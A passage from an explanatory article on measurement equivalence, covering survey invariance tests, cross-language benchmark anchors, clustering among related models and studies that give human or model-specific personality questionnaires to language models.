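Each restriction makes the model fit the data a little worse. The tester accepts metric equivalence if the fit hardly changes from version 1 to version 2, and scalar equivalence if it hardly changes from version 2 to version 3.

A chi-square test can show whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce, but with many respondents it rejects equivalence over trivial differences. Testers therefore also use measures of fit that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, so its best value is 0. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, cites a common rule from 2007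 that a restriction is acceptable if it changes the CFI by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015.

Bratt applied these tests to European Social Survey data from 546,954 people in 39 countries, collected between 2002 and 2024. Respondents rated their trust in others and in political institutions from 0 to 10. The first version of the model fitted very well in every round, with a CFI of at least 0.99. The chi-square test rejected both metric and scalar equivalence across countries, while the 2007 rule gave some support for metric equivalence but none for scalar. Strictly speaking, researchers should not use these questions to rank countries by trust.

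When a restriction fails, the tester can look for the items responsible. The modification index estimates how much the chi-square value would fall if one restricted parameter could vary between groups (Cheung, 2025, *Measurement Invariance*). The tester can then let the worst parameters vary and keep the others equal. This is called partial equivalence, and it depends on the remaining items being sound.

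### Why some items must serve as anchors

Suppose models do worse on the Swahili version of a test than on the English one. Every item may have become one unit harder in translation, or the models may be one unit less able in Swahili. The one-parameter formula contains only the difference θ − b, so both explanations predict the same answers. Rating scales have the same problem. In the example with intercepts of 2 and 2.5, the second group's answer of 3.5 would also fit an intercept of 2 and a trait level of 3.

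To choose between the explanations, the tester has to assume either that the groups are equally able or that certain items, called anchors, did not change. The first assumption is implausible for a model working in English and Swahili. Under the second, the tester uses the anchors to line up the two scales and then checks the other items.

Suppose four items have these estimated difficulties before the scales are lined up:

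| Item | English | Swahili | Shift | Shift with items 1–3 as anchors | Shift with item 4 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Item 4 appeared harder in translation when the first three items were the anchors, but those three appeared easier when item 4 was the anchor. The answers alone can't show which interpretation is right, though a fault in one item is more plausible than the same fault in three. A bilingual reader could check the translation of item 4.

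Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchor items to test translated versions of GSM8K and MMLU on more than 100 models. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages. After aligning each language with English, they tested the remaining items for shifts in difficulty, correcting for the number of tests. They concluded that certain items, rather than whole languages, account for the instability.

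This choice of anchors avoids assuming that models are equally able in every language, but it can't detect a translation that makes all the items harder by the same amount. The items' ranks stay the same, so the anchors look stable. The method can therefore find items that are unusually hard in Swahili, but it can't show whether a low Swahili average is due to the models or to the translation as a whole.

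### How strict the requirement should be

Researchers who compare countries have argued for years about what to do when a questionnaire fails these tests. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) state the strict position that without scalar equivalence, researchers often cannot meaningfully compare averages or confidently rank countries. They also acknowledge that scalar equivalence is particularly hard to establish.

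The political scientist Christian Welzel considers the requirement of measurement equivalence misguided. *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) contains his reply to a critique of an article he wrote with Ronald Inglehart. Welzel objected to treating "internal coherence," or how well the items hang together, as the main test of quality, because researchers may then reject a measure with strong "external linkages," meaning that it is related to the things it should be related to. A measure of democratic values, for example, might predict which countries are democracies even if its items correlate differently in each country.

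Welzel and colleagues extended the argument in a 2021 article, *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes*. Their later reply to critics, *Against the Mainstream*, restates it and describes failures of equivalence as an arithmetic artifact of comparing groups with different averages on scales with fixed ends. For instance, if nearly everyone in a country gives every item the highest rating, the answers vary little, so the correlations between items can look weak even if the items mean the same there as in other countries.

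They also argue, as Bratt explains, that country averages are less vulnerable than individual scores, because errors in individual answers largely cancel out. And they question whether items must correlate. Bratt gives the example of a survey that adds up the beer, wine and spirits people drink. The total is a sensible measure of alcohol consumption even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine.

Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). Their main objection to the argument from external linkages is that it is circular, because a correlation between countries' scores and something else is meaningful only if the scores are comparable. They give two examples in which ignoring this substantially distorts the conclusions. Such a distortion could arise if people in rich countries chose higher ratings out of politeness. Their trust scores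 would then correlate with national wealth, as a theory might predict, even if they were no more trusting than anyone else.

This objection seems right to me about external linkages, but it does not show how often failed tests lead to wrong conclusions.

Bratt's survey data offer some evidence on that question. Bratt compared each country's simple average with a score from a method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ somewhat between countries and adjusts for the differences. Across countries, the two scores correlated at 0.994 or more for trust in other people and 0.983 or more for political trust, so a researcher who ignored the failed test of scalar equivalence would have ranked the countries almost identically.

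There were exceptions, such as political trust in Belgium over time, where the correlation was only 0.786. Simple averages also made the results look more precise than the elaborate method did. Close agreement with the elaborate method is reassuring only if that method is a good standard, and some critics of equivalence testing do not accept it as one.

Bratt also found a case in which the test missed a fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, without an interviewer. Reported trust in those countries fell sharply in that round and recovered in the next, probably because people give less flattering answers when no interviewer is present. Yet the test found fewer unequal parameters in that round than in the rounds before and after it (for trust in other people, 6.9 percent compared with 7.6 and 11.4 percent). Bratt therefore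 distinguishes invariance, which means passing the statistical test, from equivalence, which means that the scores are comparable.

A likely reason for the miss is that the change lowered the answers to all the items together, as a real fall in trust would. Tests of language models have the same problem. If a whole benchmark leaked to one model family, every item would become easier for that family, and the item scores alone could not distinguish the leak from a real gain in ability.

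The size of a fault matters more than whether a test detects it. If one item in ten has an intercept that is 0.5 too high in one group, that group's average rises by 0.05. This is negligible when the groups are one point apart, but not when they are 0.1 apart. If all ten items have the same fault, the average rises by 0.5, and a test of equivalence may not detect it.

### What counts as a group of models

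These methods were designed for samples of separate people from a defined population, such as adults in Norway. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on what the equivalent would be for language models.

Some researchers treat one model as a population and its repeated answers as the respondents. Sühr and colleagues did this to illustrate their argument, giving GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. They had to exclude 18 items from the analysis because the model answered them the same way every time. They acknowledge that this approach is disputable. A loading describes how answers change as the trait varies between respondents, but if the trait is a stable property of the model, it is the same in all 100 runs, and the differences between runs are only random error. Researchers can create more variety by giving the model different personas, but then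 they are studying the personas as well as the model.

The alternative is to treat each model as one respondent. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard alone has about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few pre-trained models. Versions of the same model share most of their training data and often their mistakes. If the original model memorized a test item, dozens of its modified versions may get that item right for the same reason.

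Survey researchers have a formula for respondents who resemble one another, such as members of the same household. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, discuss it in connection with repeated answers from the same model:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of respondents in a cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between respondents in the same cluster. The same reasoning applies to models with a common ancestor. Suppose a study includes 100 models, 20 from each of five families, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5, so the 100 models provide about as much information as nine or ten unrelated models (100/10.5). A standard error calculated without this correction would be less than a third of its proper size, and many fair items would appear to function differently.

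The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. The real one probably varies from item to item and could be close to 1 for an item the original model memorized. Correcting for clusters is also unreliable when there are few of them. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50, and note that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time. A study of five families is well below that range, however many models it includes.

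If every model in one group descends from Llama and every model in the other from Qwen, a study of measurement equivalence in effect compares only two pre-trained models. It can show that an item works differently for these two families, but not that it works differently for, for example, American and Chinese models in general.

Equivalence can fail even between models developed from the same original model. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's overall score considerably by training it further on law. Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to say that this increases the model's general intelligence. The model will do better on the law questions and worse on the chemistry questions than a model with the same total score but no extra legal training. Someone who regards MMLU as a simple tally of knowledge can accept this, but must defend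 counting law almost six times as heavily as chemistry.

Testers can give a language model the same item again in a new conversation, changing only the wording, the language or the order of the options. A person would remember the first attempt, but the model has no record of it. The model's parameters are the same both times, so a consistent change in its answers must come from what the tester changed. This lets testers check directly for some faults that survey researchers can only infer from the answers of different people. Comparisons between languages still need anchors, because a model may be less able in one of them.

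## Questionnaires written for people and answered by models

Researchers have given language models dozens of questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, often without assigning the model any role, and read the scores as a description of the model itself. Developers want such descriptions because they deliberately shape how their models behave. Safety researchers want to know whether a model leans toward risky or harmful choices, and some social scientists hope to use models in place of human participants. Giving a model a questionnaire also takes far less work than observing it in hundreds of situations.

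Researchers have used tests written for people to describe models as risk-averse or risk-seeking and to credit them with stable, liberal-leaning political views and Western values (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a "scientifically validated" test by Serapio-García and colleagues for measuring and influencing the personality of chatbots. Their prompts included self-descriptions for the model to match, so their results describe models playing many characters.

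Anyone who compares a model's score with a person's assumes measurement equivalence between models and people.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

An early formal challenge to this assumption came from Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with no role and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Some items were forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and others were reverse-keyed. Once a tester has flipped the reverse-keyed answers, a consistent respondent should average about the same on both kinds. The researchers therefore calculated:

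agree bias = average score on forward-keyed items − average flipped score on reverse-keyed items

A program that answered 5 ("strongly agree") to everything would score 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5, which means they tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. A bias of 1.5 is very rare in people. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 percent of people, which is unusual but could be chance.

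The researchers then checked whether the models' answers to another questionnaire, the 60-item BFI-2, had the five-factor structure found in people. Without a role, the models gave nearly the same answers every time, which left too little variation to analyze, so the researchers created variation by giving each model 100 short self-descriptions to match or by fixing its first answer. No model's answers showed the five-factor structure.

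With the self-descriptions, the comparative fit index for the five-factor model was between 0.24 and 0.58, far below the usual standard of 0.95. The index for people was also below the standard, at 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so comparing the models with people is more informative than comparing them with the standard. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal the poor fit. When Llama 2 could see its earlier answers, its alpha averaged 0.94, higher than the 0.87 for people, although the five-factor model fitted its answers very badly.

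### Separating the trait from the response bias

Three models are too few to show what causes differences between models in general. Meyer and colleagues tested 56, treating each as one respondent, on the 300-item IPIP-NEO and compared them with 20,993 people. The models had no assigned character and saw each item in a new conversation. The researchers described each answer with this equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

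Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and θ is the respondent's trait level. The key, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, b, is the respondent's tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content, and ε is random error. A higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas a positive bias raises answers to both.

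Suppose a model's raw answers average 4.0 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

trait = 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2

bias = (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8

A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would give the model 4.0 and call it agreeable. A tester who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.6 to 2.4 and call the same model disagreeable. With equal numbers of both kinds, the bias cancels out and the score is 3.2, slightly above the midpoint. (The agree bias is always twice b, so GPT-4's 0.6 in the earlier study corresponds to a bias of 0.3 in this equation.)

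The correlation between respondents' raw averages on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items also shows why respondents differ. It will be negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high averages on the forward-keyed items will have low ones on the reverse-keyed items, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The table shows the results.

| Trait | Correlation in 56 models | Correlation in 20,993 people |
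|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If the equation's assumptions hold, bias accounts for (1 + correlation)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, this is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84 percent, in models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9 percent, in people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of that between people.

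Meyer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding these models still left correlations between +0.55 and +0.74. Language models often misread negations, which are common in reverse-keyed items, yet leaving out the items with negations hardly changed the correlations. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were not significantly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. The proprietary models' typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

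The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models in the study leaned toward low numbers, even though developers often train models to please users, which might make them agree too readily. Each model's bias was fairly consistent in direction and size within the same kind of questionnaire, so it was not just noise.

The figure of 81 to 90 percent describes differences between models, so it does not show that models have no traits. If training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, bias would account for 100 percent of the differences between them. In this sample, most of the trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so there was little sign of a strong trait shared by all the models. Many of the models were also related to one another, which makes the exact percentages less certain than a sample of 56 suggests. However, this seems unlikely to have turned a strongly negative correlation into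 a strongly positive one for all five traits.

### When one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Many questionnaires lack balanced keying, which means having equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Without it, a response bias can look like a consistent trait. To measure this effect, Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks about risk that 1,507 people had also completed.

The same idea applies to tasks in which respondents choose between gambles. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that is biased toward the letter B will appear risk-seeking. The tester can separate the two tendencies by making the risky gamble option A in half the problems.

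Across all 29 scales and tasks, the share of reverse-keyed items almost completely predicted how consistent the models' answers looked. That share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the items were nearly unrelated, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. The pattern was similar when the researchers showed models their earlier answers or reversed the order of the options.

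Balanced keying therefore keeps response bias out of the total score, but the score still can't measure a trait if the answers don't reflect one. People's answers on balanced scales were still clearly related to one another, while the models' answers mostly were not. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half the items, which would be easier than writing opposite statements, but they have not tested this.

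They also compared each model's profile on the forward-keyed items with its profile on the reverse-keyed ones. The average bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 in models and was 0.09 for the average person. This comparison makes people look somewhat less biased than they are, because averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual tendencies to agree or disagree. The bias was larger on the risk scales (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). The researchers suggest that models may have seen more text about personality tests in training.

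### Inventories in the training data

Psychologists publish their questionnaires and scoring keys, so models have probably been trained on both. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for knowledge of four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory, one about values, one about moral judgments, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

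The models were poor at reciting items. Given an inventory's name and an item's number, they produced text whose similarity in meaning to the real item averaged 0.31, where 1 means identical. A general definition of the trait scored 0.32, so the average result gives no sign that the models had memorized the particular items. GPT-5 scored 0.56. When the researchers hid the most important word in each item, the models restored it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. A model could guess some of these words from the rest of the sentence, but probably not 79 percent of them, because an item such as "I see myself as someone who is reserved" gives almost no clue to its last word.

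The models were much better at identifying which trait an item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Guessing would give about 0.2 on the Big Five Inventory. They could also usually work out how many points each reply earns, with an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for random answers. When asked for the reply that would produce a particular score, the models missed it by an average of 0.45 points, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for random replies. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points overall and hit every requested score on the Big Five Inventory.

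Han and colleagues interpret all these results as signs of contamination, but the scoring results are weak evidence of it. A model could infer from the wording alone that an extravert should disagree with an item about being reserved, even if the item wasn't in its training data. GPT-5's success at restoring hidden words is better evidence that it had seen the items.

A model that can apply the scoring key when prompted does not necessarily do so in an ordinary personality test. The researchers' prompt named the trait and the target score, and told the model to allow for reverse-keyed items. An ordinary test prompt includes none of this, so to use the key, a model would have to infer what the item measures, select a score to present and answer accordingly.

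The response bias is evidence that many models do not use the scoring key to appear agreeable. A model that did so would agree with the forward-keyed items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones, so its trait estimate would be high and its bias close to zero. Most of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested did not show this pattern. But they tested mostly small open models, and the leading proprietary models are more familiar with the inventories and less biased. To find out whether those models rely on the published items, a tester could write new items for the same traits and compare the answers. GSM1k used a similar approach for math problems.

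### Small differences between models

Many inventory items make little sense for a program. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties," which presupposes a body. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examined whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing language models. They found that the original items were not, but that versions adapted for language models could be. They then gave the most suitable inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

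Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. In people, these traits are separate, so someone can easily be sociable but careless. Better items therefore did not make the scores equivalent to human personality scores.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. A shift that affects most models in the same way shows how the training changes their answers, even though it does little to distinguish the models from one another.

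### Answers that change with the order of the questions

Small changes to the procedure can also alter a model's answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers to the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. They presented the items in 250 orders, with the model's earlier answers visible, and wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. Most of the tests ran at temperature 0, so the variation came from these changes.

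Larger models answered more consistently, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Trait scores may be steadier than individual answers, because the Big Five Inventory has about nine items per trait. If answers to those items varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Larger models may also appear more consistent partly because their scores were more extreme than people's, and a model that nearly always answers 5 has little room to vary.

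Models that reasoned before answering gave more variable answers than those that answered directly, because they produced different justifications on different runs. Showing models their earlier answers made large models more consistent but small ones much less consistent.

When the researchers rewrote the items for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects," the answers varied about as much as they had with the original items. Unsuitable wording therefore can't be the whole cause of the instability. The researchers did not give people the items in 250 different orders, so the study does not show how much more unstable the models' answers are than people's.

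### One factor across 45 questionnaires

If questionnaires measured different traits in models, the models' scores should vary along many separate dimensions. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including values, empathy and well-being. They calculated one score per questionnaire, weighting the items to capture the main pattern in the models' answers instead of using the official scoring key. They then looked for the combination of scores that captured the most variation between models.

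This factor accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation, and the next largest for 12.0 percent. The larger factor's correlations with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores were above 0.50 in absolute value. The correlations reached 0.95 for a test of empathy and 0.94 for one of mindfulness.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the shared factor partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations. To check this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human, so that a model could agree with a statement about grief without claiming to feel any. They calculated a score for each model from the items on which this instruction reduced disagreement between models. The score correlated 0.86 with the factor.

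Three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, also rated the content of several hundred items. Models high on the factor tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. The relation with social desirability was stronger. But six rated properties together explained only 22.1 percent of the differences in how strongly items were related to the factor.

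A habit of choosing high numbers could also create a factor that runs through many questionnaires, especially since the item weights came from the models' own answers. This habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would raise the answers to every item, but agreement with some items, including ones about loneliness and impulsivity, was associated with lower scores on the factor. Whatever the factor is, a model's scores on tests of empathy and mindfulness are not independent pieces of information about the model.

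### The argument for tests made for AI

In their position paper, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not lead anyone to conclude that the robot was dead.

Their argument begins with how psychologists make a test. Psychologists choose a population, such as English-speaking adults, and define the traits on which its members differ. They then write items, try them out on a sample, keep the ones that work and decide how to score them. Few psychologists would dispute that a score gets its meaning from this whole process, and that the items alone are therefore not the test.

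The next premise is that language models do not belong to the population for which the test was made, so its items may work differently for them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues give the example of an item about being inventive, which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 percent (0.60²) of the variance in answers. In 100 repeated runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6 percent, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24). This example is much weaker evidence for the premise than the studies of 56 and 244 models, because it treats repeated runs of one model as separate respondents.

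They also argue that the traits themselves may not apply to models, even if the items worked similarly for models and people. Psychologists derived the Big Five from differences in how people, who have bodies and social lives, think, feel and behave. Anxiety may be meaningless for a language model, and a tendency to refuse harmless requests has no obvious place in a human inventory. This premise is plausible but harder to test, because badly chosen items could produce the same results as traits that don't apply.

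Finally, they reject the idea that human-like scores show human-like traits. In one human sample, average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that gave the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire would score exactly 3 on every trait after the tester flipped the reverse-keyed items. A finding of "no significant difference" between a model's average and people's average is therefore very weak evidence that the model has human-like traits.

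These premises establish that a model's score on a human inventory needs new validation before anyone reads it as a personality trait, but they do not quite establish that researchers should stop using human tests, because one might pass that validation for some trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues allow for this by saying that researchers need substantial evidence before applying human constructs to models. They also acknowledge that comparing models with people on human tests can give useful information about what models can do.

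Tests made for AI would have their own problems. Companies replace models so quickly that a test calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's, and developers may train on any test that becomes popular. Researchers would also have to find out which traits distinguish models.

### A questionnaire built for models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire specifically for language models. Its 300 items described things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers and derived the traits from the models' answers instead of from a theory of human personality.

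Five traits emerged, measured by 100 of the items. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, and deference means staying within the request's scope and withholding judgment. Guardedness means caution and refusal, boldness means originality and confidence, and verbosity means adding preambles, disclaimers and offers. None was significantly related to a Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each trait, and the same structure appeared in both halves of the data.

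To see whether the answers matched behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The table shows how strongly the measures of each trait correlated across the 25 models.

| Trait | Questionnaire and people's ratings | Questionnaire and AI ratings | People's ratings and AI ratings |
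|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI raters agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched people's ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

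Errors in the ratings cannot explain all of this gap. Given how reliable the people's ratings were, a questionnaire that measured the behavior perfectly would have had correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with them. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings of the five traits, but its questionnaire scores still had no positive correlation with those ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, but with only 25 models its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was also almost unrelated to how many words the models wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

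For responsiveness, the questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A tester who had checked the questionnaire only against AI ratings might have declared it valid, which is a reason for caution when using language models as graders. The difference between the correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the test needs repeating on more models.

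In this study, questionnaire items written about the behavior of language models produced a clear set of traits and high reliability, but the scores predicted little of the models' behavior. This makes it harder to attribute every problem with giving questionnaires to models to human vocabulary. The result is compatible with the position of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, who want new tests to go through full validation, including a check that scores predict behavior.

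The questionnaire format may be partly responsible. Contreras wrote both direct statements and items that described a situation and offered four responses. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07), even when they concerned the same kind of behavior. The 20 requests may also have given models too few chances to show some of the traits.

### When stated intentions predict behavior

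Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20, whereas people's stated intentions about a specific action correlate at about 0.47 with what they do. They therefore asked 11 models both kinds of question. A general item might be about being a cautious person, and a specific one about intending to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The models then played the game or did one of three other tasks, which measured honesty about their own confidence, giving in to others' opinions, and implicit bias.

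When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in the card game, honesty and conformity tasks. For the best Big Five traits, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.07. In the implicit-bias task, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

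These correlations come from running each model under about 54 settings, so they measure whether a model's answers and actions change together. Contreras tested a different question, whether the models that describe themselves as most careful are the most careful. The correlations also varied greatly between models. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a tester could not know how to interpret a model's stated intentions without first observing its behavior.

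A model's input also includes its earlier answers in the same conversation, and it may simply stay consistent with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relation between self-reports and behavior disappeared for most models. It remained for implicit bias and partly for honesty, but not for conformity, where the models' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. This seriously limits the practical use of such questionnaires, because a company that tests a model before release wants to predict its behavior in later conversations. Assigning the models a persona made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behavior match those reports.

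## Role-played respondents: whether a persona can stand in for a person

If a tester gives a model the same questionnaire many times with the same prompt, the scores barely change, so the tester has only one profile. Cronbach's alpha, correlations between traits and factor structure all describe how respondents differ, so they require many profiles. For example, people who give "I talk a lot" a higher rating tend to give "I am quiet" a lower one, but a model that always rates the first statement 4 and the second 2 can't show this pattern.

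Many researchers create the missing variety with persona prompts. A model answering a questionnaire under one persona is called a simulated respondent, and researchers treat its answers as those of one person. With 1,000 personas, one model can produce data that look like a survey of 1,000 people. Some researchers use such data to study the model, while others use them as a cheap substitute for human participants, often called a silicon sample.

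### 1,250 profiles from 50 short biographies

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) applied this method to 18 models. The study combined 50 short self-descriptions, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes," with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the response scale. Each of the 1,250 resulting prompt variations counted as one respondent. With every variation, each model answered 419 items, one at a time, from two Big Five inventories and 11 scales for related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity.

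Using the same variations for every test let the researchers correlate the scores. They set four standards:

- Reliability: alpha and two similar statistics had to reach 0.70.
- Convergent validity: scores for the same trait on the two inventories had to correlate at 0.60 or more.
- Discriminant validity: that correlation had to be at least 0.40 higher, on average, than the correlations between different traits.
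- Criterion validity: trait scores had to relate to the 11 other scales at least as strongly as they do in people. Agreeable respondents, for example, should report less aggression.

The table shows averages over the five traits for ten of the models. The Flan-PaLM models are versions of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Same trait, two inventories | Gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|
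| PaLM 62B (base model) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Five of the 18 models met the standards for both convergent and discriminant validity: the three larger Flan-PaLM models, Mixtral Instruct and GPT-4o. These five also had satisfactory reliability and criterion validity, while all six base models failed.

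The criterion scores came from other questionnaires that the same simulated respondents filled in. To get closer to behavior, the researchers had four models write social media posts with prompts that set a trait at one of nine levels, using phrases such as "extremely talkative." Software then estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But these prompts stated the trait outright, so a model only had to follow the same description in both tasks.

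### The model or the character

If a novelist fills in two personality questionnaires for each of 50 characters, and the shy characters score as introverted on both, the novelist has a coherent idea of how people differ. That doesn't show whether the novelist is shy. The characters' average extraversion score doesn't show it either, since adding ten shy characters would lower it.

Similarly, correlations across personas show how consistently a model portrays characters. The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are good evidence that some models have this ability, but not that GPT-4o itself is extraverted or agreeable. To study the models themselves, researchers can treat each model as one respondent, as Plisiecki and colleagues did.

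Changing the prompt also does not produce the same variation as sampling different people. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that repeating 50 personas with different instructions does not create enough random individual variation for conventional factor analysis. They used each persona's biography 25 times, which gave 1,250 profiles. If answers based on the same biography correlated at 0.5, the design effect for clustered respondents would be 1 + 0.5 × 24 = 13, and the 1,250 profiles would provide about as much information as 96 independent ones. If those answers were identical, the profiles would provide as much information as 50 independent ones.

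The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis anyway, with what they called great caution. More than 72 percent of the items grouped with the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but less than 45 percent did for Mixtral Instruct, although that model had met the other standards.

More detailed personas create a different problem, because the description can contain the answers. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote personas from target questionnaire profiles and then answered the same questionnaire in character. Their scores were close to the targets, but the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items, so the agreement partly shows that the models can copy.

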